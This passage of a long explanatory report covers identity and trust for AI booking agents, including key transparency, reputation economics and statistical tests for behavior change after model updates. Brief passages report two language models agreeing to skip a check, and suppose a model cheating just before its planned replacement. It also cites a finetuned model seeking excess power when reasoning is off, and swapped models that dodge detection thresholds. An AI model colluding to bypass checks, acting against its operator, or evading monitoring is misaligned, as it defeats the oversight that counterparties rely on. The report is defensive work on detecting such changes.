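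The two rates are invented, and real ones are hard to find. Meta says WhatsApp handles tens of thousands of key changes per minute, but that figure includes new registrations. Yadav and colleagues note that proof of attacks with false keys is hard to get. The terminal can at least count its own harmless changes.

The calculation also fails if a thief has copied the old key. The thief's change would then be one of the 991 signed changes and cause no warning, and all 10 remaining warnings would be false alarms. If the terminal accepts only changes signed with the committed next key, a change by a thief who has only the old key will cause a warning again.

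### Key transparency

Signed changes don't help a new customer that has no old key to compare with. The customer has to get the agent's key from somewhere, and a dishonest directory could supply a false one. Key transparency makes such a lie visible by having everyone check the same public record. For a directory of agents, it would work like this:

1. The directory stores each agent's name with its key. It records a change by adding a new version and never deletes the fact that an earlier version existed.
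2. It signs one hash of all its entries, the tree head, as ANS does for its log.
3. When a customer looks up an agent, the directory returns the key and a short proof that the entry is part of that tree.
4. The operator's software regularly looks up its own agent and raises an alarm if it finds a key the operator didn't create.
5. An independent auditor checks that each new tree only adds to the previous one, and signs its head. The auditor signs only one version, so the operator and the customer know they are checking the same record.

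The directory can keep its customer list private by using a keyed function to turn each name into a random-looking value. The auditor can then see that an entry has changed but not whose it is.

CONIKS made the idea practical for messaging in 2015. In its design, message providers would publish such records and audit one another. Google built a version close to CONIKS and later abandoned it, according to *Speranza* (2023), a paper on software signing. WhatsApp launched its own version in 2023, building on CONIKS and two later designs. According to Apple's *Advancing iMessage security*, iMessage uses CONIKS's data structure and adds signed promises to record a new key, so a phone can use the key before the record updates. Facebook Messenger followed in November 2025, according to Meta's *Key transparency comes to Messenger* (2025), and Signal in August 2026.

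Cloudflare now audits WhatsApp's directory, and the security company Trail of Bits audits Signal's for free (Trail of Bits, 2026). In 2022, Yadav and colleagues saw no evidence that outside organizations would be willing to audit messaging providers, and designed a system in which users' own phones did the auditing.

The IETF is working on a common key transparency protocol. *Key Transparency Protocol* (McMillion and Linker, 2026) is not yet a standard, and its latest working-group draft was published on November 2. The messaging systems protect people's chat keys, so an agent directory would still have to build its own service on the same methods.

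### Attacks that come to light only afterwards

Key transparency mostly detects attacks and doesn't prevent them. In *Introducing Automatic Key Verification* (2026), Yen says that Signal's checks ensure tampering will "eventually" come to light. How long that takes depends on the attack:

| Attack | What reveals it | When |
|---|---|---|
| The directory shows the terminal a false key and shows the firm the real one | The auditors won't sign both records | In Signal's system, within about a week |
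| The directory adds a false key to the record that everyone sees | The firm's check of its own entry | At the firm's next check |
| The directory adds a false key and restores the real one before the firm looks | The terminal's second lookup, which shows that the key has changed again | When the terminal next checks |
| A thief takes over the firm's account and registers a new key | Nothing in the record is wrong. The firm may notice a key it didn't create | At the firm's next check, if it still has access |
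| A thief copies the agent's existing key | Nothing, because no key has changed | Never, by this method |

The week in the first row comes from a setting in Signal's app. Trail of Bits explains that the app requires three auditors, one of them Signal itself, to have endorsed the record within the past seven days. A malicious server could therefore show two versions of the record for up to a week before users saw warnings. An agent that makes 12 bookings an hour would make 2,016 in that week.

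In the second row, the key change looks ordinary to the terminal. Only the firm knows that it didn't make the change, and it may have trouble convincing anyone else. Yadav and colleagues found that key transparency detects some impersonation without producing proof of it. Two conflicting tree heads are better evidence, because a user who finds them can publish proof that the directory misbehaved (McMillion, 2026, *Key Transparency Architecture*).

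McMillion also suggests refusing keys that are too new, which comes closer to prevention. If the firm's software checks its entry every hour and the auditors sign within a day, the terminal could hold large bookings under a new key for two days. By then, the firm or an auditor should have objected to a fraudulent key. But after a real theft the firm needs its new key to work immediately, so the terminal should apply the delay only when it lacks better evidence, such as a signature from the committed next key.

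### A response policy for an automated counterparty

The terminal's software has to act before anyone can investigate. The policy below uses the booking agent's limits, and another business would choose its own.

| What arrives | What the software does at once | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| A change signed by the committed next key | Accepts the new key, rejects new bookings under the old one and notifies the firm | Nothing, unless the firm objects |
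| A change signed only by the old key | Accepts up to five containers in total from both keys and holds the rest | Confirms the change with the firm, then blocks whichever key is false or out of date |
| An unsigned change | Rejects the new key and keeps accepting the old one | Calls the firm |
| Conflicting histories | Stops accepting new bookings and saves both versions | Asks the firm to resolve the conflict and warns other customers |
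| The same key with a new model version | Keeps the account open and starts a review | Checks every booking above five containers for two weeks |

If only the old key has signed a key change, the terminal can't determine which key to block until somebody calls the firm, so it sets a combined limit on what the two keys can do. If the firm has already reported the old key stolen, the terminal should reject any change signed only by that key. A firm planning a routine rotation can avoid the limit by confirming the rotation a week ahead, much as an SSH server announces its next key.

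**Unsigned changes.** The terminal should reject an unsigned key change and leave the firm's account alone unless the firm reports a theft. If it froze the whole account, any stranger could stop the firm's bookings by sending one message with a made-up key. The terminal should also keep the bookings it has already confirmed.

The caller must use a phone number from the contract, because an attacker can put any number in a message. A convincing explanation in the message isn't evidence either. The software should enforce this rule in ordinary code, since the Berlin prototype described earlier showed that two language models can agree to skip a check. If the firm confirms that it lost its old key, the terminal can attach the new one to the same account, keep the payment history, and record who confirmed the loss and when. Until the firm answers, the holder of the new key can still make prepaid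 bookings, as any stranger could.

**Conflicting histories.** If two valid versions of a key event log conflict, the terminal shouldn't choose the longer or newer one, since a thief can produce either. It should first check whether the conflict comes from a recovery after a key theft, which KERI's rules allow. If not, and only in this case, it should stop accepting the old key as well as the new one. The firm then has to show which version is its own with evidence from outside the log, such as approval from its company identifier.

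When a counterparty keeps its key but changes its model version, SSH and Signal give no warning, because they compare only keys. If an administrator replaces all the software on a server but keeps the host key, users connect as before. Signal may show a notice when the same person reinstalls the app, but not when a different person picks up an unlocked phone. The terminal therefore has to start its day-90 review from the new version entry or, if the firm never files one, from a clause in the contract or the bookings themselves.

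## What a continuing identifier implies about future behavior

Suppose the terminal's staff checked 200 of the agent's bookings by hand before day 90, and the agent kept its promise every time by using the slot or cancelling it early enough. On day 90 the terminal finds a new model version under the agent's old identifier and key. It now has to estimate how often the new model will keep that promise.

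An unchanged identifier might reassure it in three ways:

| Argument | What it needs in order to hold |
|---|---|
| **Key control.** The same party still controls the agent's key | Safe keys and authorized key changes. Even then, it gives no forecast of conduct |
| **Incentive.** Bad behavior would cost the holder a valuable name | Customers notice bad behavior and connect it with the name. The name is worth more than a betrayal, and a new one is slow or costly to build up. Whoever would lose the name can control what the agent does |
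| **Record.** Others can see how the agent behaved after earlier updates | The history is genuine and complete, and the next update resembles the earlier ones |

Control of a key doesn't predict conduct, because a fraudster can guard a key as carefully as an honest firm. The other two arguments correspond to a distinction in *Seller Reputation*, a survey of the economics by Bar-Isaac and Tadelis (2008). Customers may be learning about something the seller can't change, such as a chef's talent, or they may be relying on the seller to work hard to avoid losing them. Both apply to the booking agent, because the new model's competence is like the chef's talent, while the firm chooses whether to test the model and pay the bills.

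### A forecast for day 91

Before the first booking, the terminal might assume a uniform prior, meaning that every rate of kept promises from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the agent has then kept s of n promises, the probability that it keeps the next one is (s + 1)/(n + 2). For 200 out of 200, this is 201/202, or about 0.995.

That forecast applies to the old model. Let q be the probability that the agent's behavior carries over the update. If it doesn't, the terminal is dealing with an unknown system, whose rate of kept promises is a fresh draw with a mean of 0.5. The forecast becomes:

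0.995q + 0.5(1 − q)

| Situation | Forecast for the next promise | Average number broken in the next 200 |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.995 | 1 |
| Update, q = 0.9 | 0.95 | 11 |
| Update, q = 0.5 | 0.75 | 50 |
| Update, q = 0 | 0.5 | 100 |

The terminal can estimate q by counting updates in the same way. If all eight earlier updates preserved the agent's behavior, q is 0.9. On day 90 the terminal has no earlier updates to count, so q is 0.5 and the forecast is only 0.75. Raising q to 0.99 would take 98 updates that all preserved the agent's behavior.

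The averages are a little misleading because they combine two cases. At q = 0.9, the new model will most likely break about one promise in 200, as the old one did, but there is a one-in-ten chance that it is much worse. The first few bookings are strong evidence of which case holds. If the new model breaks its first promise, the probability that behavior carried over drops from 90% to about 8%, because the old behavior would rarely produce such a failure. If q starts at 0.5 and the model keeps its first ten promises, that probability rises to 91% and the forecast to 0.99. This is a good argument for a short, strict review after each update.

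The mean of 0.5 is also low for a firm that tests its software. If new systems from similar firms keep 95% of their promises and the terminal uses 0.95 as the mean instead, the forecast at q = 0.5 is 0.97, and an error in q changes the forecast much less.

### When past updates are a poor guide

Counting all updates together makes sense only if they are alike. Eight edits to the booking agent's instructions provide little evidence about how it will behave after a change of model. If only one of eight earlier updates replaced the model, the terminal should count one out of one, which gives q = 2/3 and a forecast of 0.83. It can do this only if the version entries show which part changed.

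After the sale on day 240, the buyer's staff choose and test the updates, so the seller's good record with updates is mostly evidence about people who no longer run the agent. An agent may also have kept 200 routine promises without ever facing a port closure. In that case, its past bookings and updates don't show how it would handle one.

Another problem is selection. If each update had only a 50% chance of preserving behavior, about 1 agent in 256 would still behave the same after eight updates. An operator could start 256 agents, retire those that changed, and show customers the one that remained. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* warns of a related abuse, in which one party runs swarms of cloned or model-swapped agents to evade reputation systems.

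The history may also be fake. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for public registries of agents, and its contracts have run on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that most identities registered under it were placeholders, and that reputation manipulation was widespread on all three blockchains it examined. *AgentValve* (2026) cites a median cost of $0.055 for submitting one feedback record on Ethereum, so 200 false reports of kept promises would cost $11. A customer who trusted them would make the same 0.995 forecast. The terminal's own 200 checks are much better evidence because the firm can't write them. For public feedback, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends tying each report to a verifiable interaction.

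The age of ratings is easier to correct for. The Beta reputation system, a 2002 method cited in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026), uses the same counting rule but can give older ratings less weight. This suits gradual change, but a sudden change of model needs a separate discount on the day it happens, which q provides.

### When a new name costs nothing

A continuing identifier can give its holder a reason to behave well even if past behavior is a poor predictor of future behavior, provided the holder wants to keep the name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) examines what happens when anyone can drop a name with a bad reputation and return as a newcomer.

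In the model, players meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both cheat, each gets 0. A player who cheats a cooperator gets 2, and the victim loses 1. After each round, a fraction α of the players leaves and newcomers take their place. Everyone can see the full history of every name.

If players can't change names, they can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round, and cooperation is almost complete. If they can change names freely, a cheater can collect the payoff of 2 and return under a new name. The players could all respond to any single act of cheating by refusing to cooperate, but then one mistaken keystroke would end cooperation for everyone.

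A more robust solution is to impose dues on newcomers. A newcomer cooperates with an established player, who is allowed to cheat the newcomer some of the time. A cheat who changes names then owes these dues again. If players stay for ten rounds on average (α = 0.1), established players have to cheat newcomers in about 58% of their meetings to make changing names unprofitable. The group then loses α/(2 − α), or about 5%, of the benefit of full cooperation. Newcomers bear this loss even if they are honest. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium can do significantly better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes.

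The terminal already makes unknown agents pay dues when it asks them to prepay. In the model, giving newcomers small starting limits wastes more than having them pay dues to established players, because small limits make both sides miss out on trade. For a real terminal, though, starting small also limits losses from customers it doesn't yet know.

An entry fee could replace the dues, but a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may keep out a poor honest player. Friedman and Resnick prefer an identifier that each person can get only once for a given market. The person disguises a new public key with a random number, and an intermediary checks the person's real identity and signs the disguised key without seeing the original. The signature remains valid after the person removes the disguise. Other players know that this person can't return under a second such identifier, but they don't know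 who the person is.

This would address a weakness of the Chinese identity system described earlier, under which a business that bans an agent can't tell whether the agent's owner has come back with another. It still depends on the intermediary detecting stand-ins. For companies, it would also have to deal with owners who set up new ones.

The model is about strangers, and it assumes that histories are accurate and that players don't know in advance when they will leave. The freight firm has a contract and a legal identity, so it can't discard its history by creating a new key, as an anonymous agent can.

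### A betrayal worth more than the name

Even if a name is expensive to replace, the expense may not be enough to deter default. Suppose the credit account saves the freight firm $2,000 a month compared with prepaying, and a new name would need 12 months to earn the same terms. If the agent has used its full $50,000 credit limit when the bill comes due, abandoning the name would lose the firm $24,000 in savings but leave $50,000 unpaid.

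If the firm pays, it keeps the next 12 months of savings, worth $24,000. If it abandons the name, it keeps the $50,000 but loses those savings and spends $1,000 on a new name. Ignoring interest and legal action, abandoning the name leaves it $25,000 better off. The firm can abandon the new name in the same way once that name has earned the same terms.

| What the terminal changes | Does abandoning the name still pay? |
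|---|---|
| It takes a deposit of more than $25,000, which the firm forfeits if it doesn't pay | No |
| It makes newcomers wait 25 months for credit instead of 12 | No. The firm would lose $51,000 to keep $50,000 |
| It ties the identifier to the firm and expects to collect the debt more than half the time | No, on average |
| It halves the credit limit, which also halves the monthly savings | Yes, by $12,000 |
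| It shares its records with two other terminals offering the same terms | No, if the firm cheats one terminal. Yes, by $77,000, if it cheats all three at once |

The lower limit reduces the terminal's loss but doesn't make the firm honest, since the name becomes less valuable along with the credit.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) builds a general model of this choice. An agent's reputation has a score and a depth, the amount of evidence behind the score, and both attract business. Without a deposit, betrayal earns at least (θ − f)v − κ more than honest work in the current period. Here v is the value of the business customers entrust to the agent, θ is the share it can steal, f is its honest earnings per dollar, and κ is the cost of starting again. With θ = 1 and f = 0.04, the freight firm's advantage in the first month is 0.96 × $50,000 − $1,000, or $47,000.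 The savings it loses over the next 11 months reduce this to $25,000.

Because v rises with reputation, a good name is more valuable to keep but also more tempting to exploit. The terminal should therefore be wary of raising the credit limit automatically as the record grows. A deposit helps, but Gatta and colleagues point out that it also ties up money, which makes honest work less profitable. Their model is theoretical, and its results depend on how quickly a cheat can rebuild a reputation. This is hard to know for agents, especially where fake feedback is easy to produce.

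### Who buys a good name?

The new owner on day 240 may have bought the booking service partly for its payment history. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models a market in which a firm's name is its only asset and customers can't see when the name changes owners. Under these assumptions, there is always a market for names, and there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names. If only good firms bought them, a good name would be proof of quality, and bad firms would then want to buy one, especially because they can't earn one through their own work.

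*Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (Mailath and Samuelson, 1998) models a market in which new firms compete to buy the names of departing ones, and examines which names each type of firm buys. Competent firms can choose high or low quality, while inept firms can produce only low quality. Customers see noisy signs of quality. A competent firm is most likely to buy an average reputation and try to improve it. An inept firm either buys a high reputation and depletes it, or buys a low one.

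An average name appeals to a competent buyer because the buyer's good results can improve its reputation, while the buyer of an excellent name pays for a reputation it can hardly improve. As a made-up example, suppose a competent firm produces a good result 90% of the time and an inept one 50%. If customers think there is a 50% chance that the firm is competent, one good result raises this to 64%. If they already think the chance is 95%, the same result raises it only to 97%.

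For the terminal, a clean record is therefore weaker evidence about a buyer than about the seller who earned it. The terminal can avoid much of this problem by requiring notice of a sale, because the result in Tadelis depends on ownership changing hands secretly. Such notice matters for any identity that an owner can sell as a token or transfer by handing over a private key.

If sales were banned, however, an owner about to retire would have little reason to protect a name that would soon be worthless to them. *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (Tadelis, 2001) shows that the prospect of selling the name can preserve the incentive to work hard until the end. The freight firm has more reason to keep the agent reliable up to day 240 if the buyer will pay for the agent's record.

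### Why good reputations fade

A long record can also weaken the incentive that produced it. Under the counting rule, one broken promise lowers the forecast from 0.86 to 0.75 after five kept promises, but only from 0.995 to 0.990 after 200. The firm could start skipping some of its tests, and the terminal might attribute the occasional bad booking to bad luck.

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, prove a general version of this. A long-lived firm sells to a series of customers who each buy once. The firm is either a committed type, which always behaves in a certain way, or an ordinary type, which does whatever pays best over time. Customers see only a public signal of the firm's behavior, and that signal is sometimes misleading. As their beliefs settle, a single lapse costs the ordinary firm almost nothing, so it lapses again. The lapses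 add up, and customers eventually learn which type it is.

The proof needs three conditions:

- Monitoring is imperfect, but customers could work out any fixed behavior from enough signals. If they could see every action, a single lapse would expose the firm, and its reputation could last.
- The firm's type never changes.
- The behavior customers expect isn't part of an equilibrium of a single transaction, so the firm needs a reason beyond that transaction to keep it up.

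Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) extend the result to a long-lived customer with private beliefs, which is closer to the terminal's position. Neither result gives a date by which a reputation must fail, and a patient firm may benefit from its reputation for a long time before it does. The booking agent's 400 days could easily fall within that period.

Updates may slow the fading, because they give customers a reason to keep watching. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, explains this with another model by Mailath and Samuelson, in which a hidden event replaces the firm's type with a fresh draw with probability λ each period. If λ is 1, customers learn nothing about the current firm from past results, so it has no reason to make an effort. If λ is 0, a long run of good results makes the reputation so secure that the firm can relax, so customers can't expect it to keep making an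 effort. In between, a firm may keep working hard if effort is cheap enough, although an equilibrium without effort also exists. If λ is 5% and half of all new draws are inept, customers can never be more than 97.5% sure that the firm is competent, so a bad result always damages its reputation.

λ plays roughly the part of 1 − q in the forecast. The terminal can keep up the pressure by putting less weight on old bookings after each update, as long as it doesn't discard them entirely.

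What the terminal measures also affects behavior. Wolitzky describes a model in which an honest mechanic has replaced so many engines that customers suspect fraud. When the next car needs a new engine, the mechanic does only a tune-up to look honest. Similarly, if the terminal marked the booking agent down for every cancellation, the firm might tell the agent to keep slots it didn't need.

### Whose incentives count?

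These models treat the firm as one decision-maker. With an AI agent, a model chooses the bookings, but the firm operating it owns the credit account and bears the loss if the name loses its value. The model's choices can diverge from the firm's interests. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that language model agents lack grounding for reputation mechanisms.

The operator's incentives still influence the model indirectly, because a firm that is harmed by its model's mistakes has a reason to test it. This incentive helps only with faults the firm can find. Anthropic had a strong reason to protect the reputation of Claude Code, yet its tests initially missed the problems behind six weeks of complaints.

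A well-behaved model is little protection against a dishonest operator. It might refuse to make bookings if told that the firm didn't intend to pay for them, but the firm could withhold that information, switch to a more compliant model, or have a clerk sign the bookings. To assess the risk of the $50,000 betrayal, the terminal therefore has to look at the firm's incentives and finances.

If the firm rents its model, the supplier's incentives also affect how the agent will behave. The supplier can change the weights, and it has little to lose if the change damages this agent's reputation. It has its own reputation with its customers to protect, but it may accept a change that suits most of them and makes container bookings worse.

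A model might also act on its own goals, in which case the risk of losing the name would restrain it only if it expected to benefit from the name later. Friedman and Resnick keep departure dates unknown in their analysis because players who choose when to leave may cheat just before they go. A model that knew the firm would replace it on day 90 could have the same incentive on day 89. The firm would still want to keep the name, but the risk of losing it would not deter the model, so the firm would need spending limits and a separate signing service to stop the model from cheating.

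## Testing whether behavior changed after an update

The terminal's forecast for day 91 depends on a guess about whether the old behavior carries over. Tests can replace part of that guess with evidence. The firm can test the new model before releasing it, and the terminal can check what the agent does afterwards.

### Changes under an unchanged name

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that caused the model to flatter users and encourage impulsive actions. The company began rolling it back three days later, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The model's name remained GPT-4o throughout. Willison (2025) notes that ChatGPT's version had received five major updates since its launch.

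Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested gpt-5-chat-latest twice, two months apart, in long conversations with a simulated user who held conspiracy theories or showed signs of delusion. The balance between helpful and harmful behavior reversed between the two tests. A provider can change the model behind a name ending in "latest", so a careful customer would choose a name whose model the provider promises not to change.

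Fixed model names are safer, but the behavior behind them can still change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment on gpt-4o-2024-08-06, run eight times in May and eight times in June. The measured effect averaged 1.18 in May and was exactly zero in every June run. The paper attributes the change to a silent update, though a fault in the surrounding software might also have produced the zeros.

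*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) gives more detail about a Claude model that was tested in two rounds. Between rounds, one measured bias halved while a related one stayed the same, and the model began refusing two questions about animals. It used step-by-step reasoning in 59% of the June runs and in all of the later ones. The weights may well have been identical in both rounds, because Anthropic says it doesn't change this model's weights or configuration under an existing name.

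Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, queried 189 endpoints (models offered by particular providers) every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a rented model behind the booking agent would change about once every 400 days. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

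Concern about behavior changing after updates goes back at least to *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). The paper found that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June, while GPT-3.5's improved. Those models are long out of date, and the study compared models that OpenAI had openly released as different versions.

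### Asking the same questions before and after

A regression suite is a fixed set of tasks that a tester runs on both versions of a system. The statistic is the difference between the two pass rates, and the tester only needs to be able to send tasks to both versions. This method suits the terminal best because the tasks can test the promises the terminal relies on.

Two runs of an unchanged model rarely score exactly the same, so Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tests each version twice. If the test is sound, the two runs should differ only by chance. In 40 such comparisons on one set of questions, 2 differed significantly at the 5% level, which is the expected number of false alarms.

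Kaplan also calculates the smallest change that a suite would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. With 30 questions in six wordings each, the smallest detectable change was about 3 percentage points for a model that nearly always gave the right answer, and 6.5 to 11 points for less consistent models. Halving it takes four times as many questions. A better grader would not have helped much, because most of the noise came from the models.

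In the most worrying result, Kaplan trained a small open model on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful, and then tested whether it would take more resources or power than a task required. With step-by-step reasoning on, it scored about 1 point worse than a copy trained only on good advice, which is within the noise, but with reasoning off it scored 30 points worse. If the freight firm tests its new model with reasoning on and later turns reasoning off to save money, the test results no longer apply.

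The test date can also matter. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) found that chatbots' ratings differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. The study took place just before the US midterm elections, which may have increased the day-to-day differences. Even so, running the old and new versions on the same day is sensible.

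### Comparing samples of text

A two-sample test doesn't judge whether answers are good. It measures whether two batches of answers could plausibly have come from the same source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send 25 prompts, about ten times each, to the model under test and to a reference model. They then count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character or token. Their statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

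MMD = average matches within batch A + average matches within batch B − 2 × average matches between A and B

If answers match in 20 positions on average within each batch but in only 15 between batches, the MMD is 20 + 20 − 2 × 15 = 10. To judge whether that is unusually large, the tester can shuffle the answers between the batches many times and recompute the MMD each time. The tester also chooses the false-alarm rate, typically 5% or 1%.

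Two newer methods are cheaper and more sensitive. Some services return the model's probabilities for the most likely next tokens. Log-probability tracking, the method used in the 189-endpoint survey, sends the single letter "x" and compares the average logarithms of these probabilities between two periods.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes using only the model's output. They look for "border inputs", prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost tied. A tiny change in the model can break the tie, so an answer that used to vary becomes constant. They repeat each prompt three times per check. An unchanged model choosing evenly between two tokens would give the same one three times with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%. A single prompt would therefore give too many false alarms, so they average over up to five prompts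 and count only changes that last at least four days.

| Method | Access needed | Control of false alarms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text from both versions, sampled with the same settings | The tester sets the rate | Median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models. In summer 2024, 11 of 31 Llama endpoints differed from Meta's published weights |
| Log-probability tracking | Token probabilities, which 23% of working endpoints on the OpenRouter service returned | In live use, an alarm needs a value 12 standard deviations above the recent average | Detected a model after a single training step |
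| Border inputs | Text produced at the lowest randomness setting | Averaging over prompts, and a four-day minimum | 8 lasting changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days |

In one of those eight cases, the provider confirmed in its public changelog that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. *DiFR* (2025) describes another approach, the rank-based uniformity test, which requires the tester to have a trusted local copy of the model and checks how that copy ranks the words in the service's answers.

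The freight firm can use these methods on its supplier, but the terminal usually can't, because it exchanges booking messages with the agent and has no direct access to the model. An alarm doesn't show that the bookings will be worse. New graphics cards at the supplier might cause one, and Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between the MMD and differences in coding accuracy. After an alarm, the firm should run its regression suite.

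### Behavioral fingerprints

Fingerprinting is an attempt to identify which known model an agent is using. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) converts each text that an agent writes into a list of numbers, averages the lists, and finds the stored template most similar to that average. It compares them by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. Prose works well for telling model versions apart, so a terminal that exchanges written messages with the booking agent could collect fingerprints from ordinary correspondence.

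*AgentTrace* (2026) instead studies how an agent calls its tools, using probes chosen because they tend to make those calls fail. The tester needs access to the tool inputs and error messages, and the software around the model must stay the same. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses a "detective" agent to steer two conversations and judge whether they came from the same combination of model and system prompt. This method is closer to what the terminal needs because it also covers edited instructions.

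Many harmless factors can disturb a fingerprint. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists random sampling, refusals, different system prompts and context length among them. A matching fingerprint is also weak evidence if the operator is dishonest. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* cites earlier work in which a provider could train a weaker model to imitate a stronger model's fingerprint.

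### PAI-Bench and the choice of grader

Zhao and Zhao do not claim that their agent behaved the same after moving between models, and their companion benchmark, PAI-Bench, shows how hard this would be to measure. PAI-Bench gives each agent 32 questions or tasks about its written identity. These test recall, acting on the stated values, resisting false claims, remembering over long conversations, accepting only authorized changes, and tracking its lineage correctly. A second model grades each answer from 0 to 1.

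The table gives the average scores of three OpenAI models. The composite identities combine motifs from the lives of several historical figures.

| Model | Overall, invented identities | Overall, composite identities | Acting on stated values, invented identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.2% | 72.7% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 66.0% | 66.5% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.2% | 81.6% | 79.7% |

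There were only eight identities of each kind, and the uncertainty ranges for Luna and Sol overlap. In a follow-up on the wording effect mentioned earlier, which used eight agents, naming the wanted items in the question raised the number of self-descriptions with all three identifiers from none to seven.

The scores also depended on the grader. For the same answers about the invented identities, Claude Opus 5 gave scores that were 12.5 points lower on average than GPT-6 Astra's, a larger difference than the 10-point gap between Luna and Sol. If the terminal changed graders on day 90, a drop in scores caused by the new grader could look like a decline in the agent.

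PAI-Bench compared agents that Zhao and Zhao had set up separately, and none of them went through an update. Testing the booking agent would require giving it the same tasks before and after the update.

### A theorem about swapped models

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* appears to offer a guarantee. Its ABCD framework combines records of an agent's algorithm, behavior, cryptographic identity and delegated authority. Theorem 1 concerns someone who secretly replaces the registered weights. It assumes that the swap moves at least one measured attribute further from its baseline than a threshold τ:

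|observed value − baseline| > τ

According to the theorem, a policy that checks this threshold will detect the swap. In the paper's example, an agent usually responds in 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15. The threshold is three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds, from the usual time, so a response time of 280 milliseconds triggers an alarm but 230 does not.

The proof is valid, but its result depends almost entirely on the assumption. The paper defends the theorem as conditional rather than circular, and accepts that whether a real swap moves a measured attribute is an empirical question, which is the question the terminal needs answered. According to a corollary, an attacker escapes detection if every measured attribute stays within its tolerance. For example, a new model that responds at the usual speed but books containers twice would pass a check on response times.

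The theorem also doesn't imply that every alarm means a swap, since a slow network could cause the same delay. If measurements follow a normal distribution, a three-standard-deviation limit gives a false alarm in 0.27% of checks. If the framework's eight behavioral attributes varied independently and the terminal checked them all once a day, it would get a false alarm about every 47 days.

The framework is more useful if the terminal directly measures whether promises are kept, for example by tracking the share of bookings that duplicate an earlier one. The terminal then needs enough bookings to detect a change in that share.

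### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the new model breaks a promise 1% of the time. Its chance of passing 300 independent trials without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. If the terminal sees no failures in 300 trials, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, the 95% upper limit after n trials without a failure is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. With one failure in 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

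Comparing two versions takes more trials, because the results for both are uncertain. Let p₁ and p₂ be their failure rates. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of trials needed for each version is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For 1% and 3%, this gives 7.84 × 0.039 / 0.0004, or about 764. The table uses a slightly more exact formula, which gives about 770.

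| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Trials per version | Time at 12 bookings an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 100 | 8 hours |
| 1% | 5% | 285 | 1 day |
| 1% | 3% | 770 | 2.7 days |
| 1% | 2% | 2,320 | 8 days |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 7,830 | 27 days |

A comparison may find no significant difference because it used too few trials. With 100 trials per version, it would miss a rise in a behavior's frequency from 1% to 3% more than 80% of the time.

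The trials must also be reasonably independent. If the firm writes 30 scenarios and rewords each one ten times, a model that fails one wording will probably fail others. With a correlation of 0.5 between wordings, the 300 trials carry about as much information as 55 independent ones, and finding no failures shows only that the failure rate is below about 5.5%. For the same reason, Kaplan treats each question, rather than each wording, as the independent unit.

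Testing several promises raises the chance of a false alarm. When nothing has changed, three independent tests at the 5% level have a 14% chance of producing at least one. Using a level of about 1.7% for each test keeps that chance near 5%.

### A procedure for day 90

The agent's three promises concern the credit limit, timely cancellation and duplicate bookings. The two companies could proceed as follows:

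1. **Save a baseline.** Before the switch, the firm runs the old model on a fixed set of booking scenarios and keeps the answers, settings and date. If it rents the model, it also finds out how long the old version will remain available.
2. **Cap the exposure.** The terminal keeps the account and its $50,000 credit limit. A person checks every booking above five containers, and the agent may owe no more than $5,000 for bookings that nobody has checked.
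3. **Test the promises.** The firm tests the new model on 300 different scenarios for each promise, in a copy of the booking system. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends writing such promises down as explicit rules and automatically blocking any update that breaks them.
4. **Compare the versions.** For each promise, the firm runs both models on 770 scenarios on the same day, with the reasoning setting and tools it will use in production. Ordinary code checks the results wherever possible. The firm also runs the old model a second time to measure the noise.
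5. **Restore the limits in stages.** The terminal relaxes its checks as evidence comes in.

| Evidence so far | Bookings that need no check by a person |
|---|---|
| A signed version entry | Up to five containers each, with at most $5,000 owed |
| No failures in 300 scenarios per promise, and no significant increase in failures against the old model | Up to five containers each, with at most $15,000 owed |
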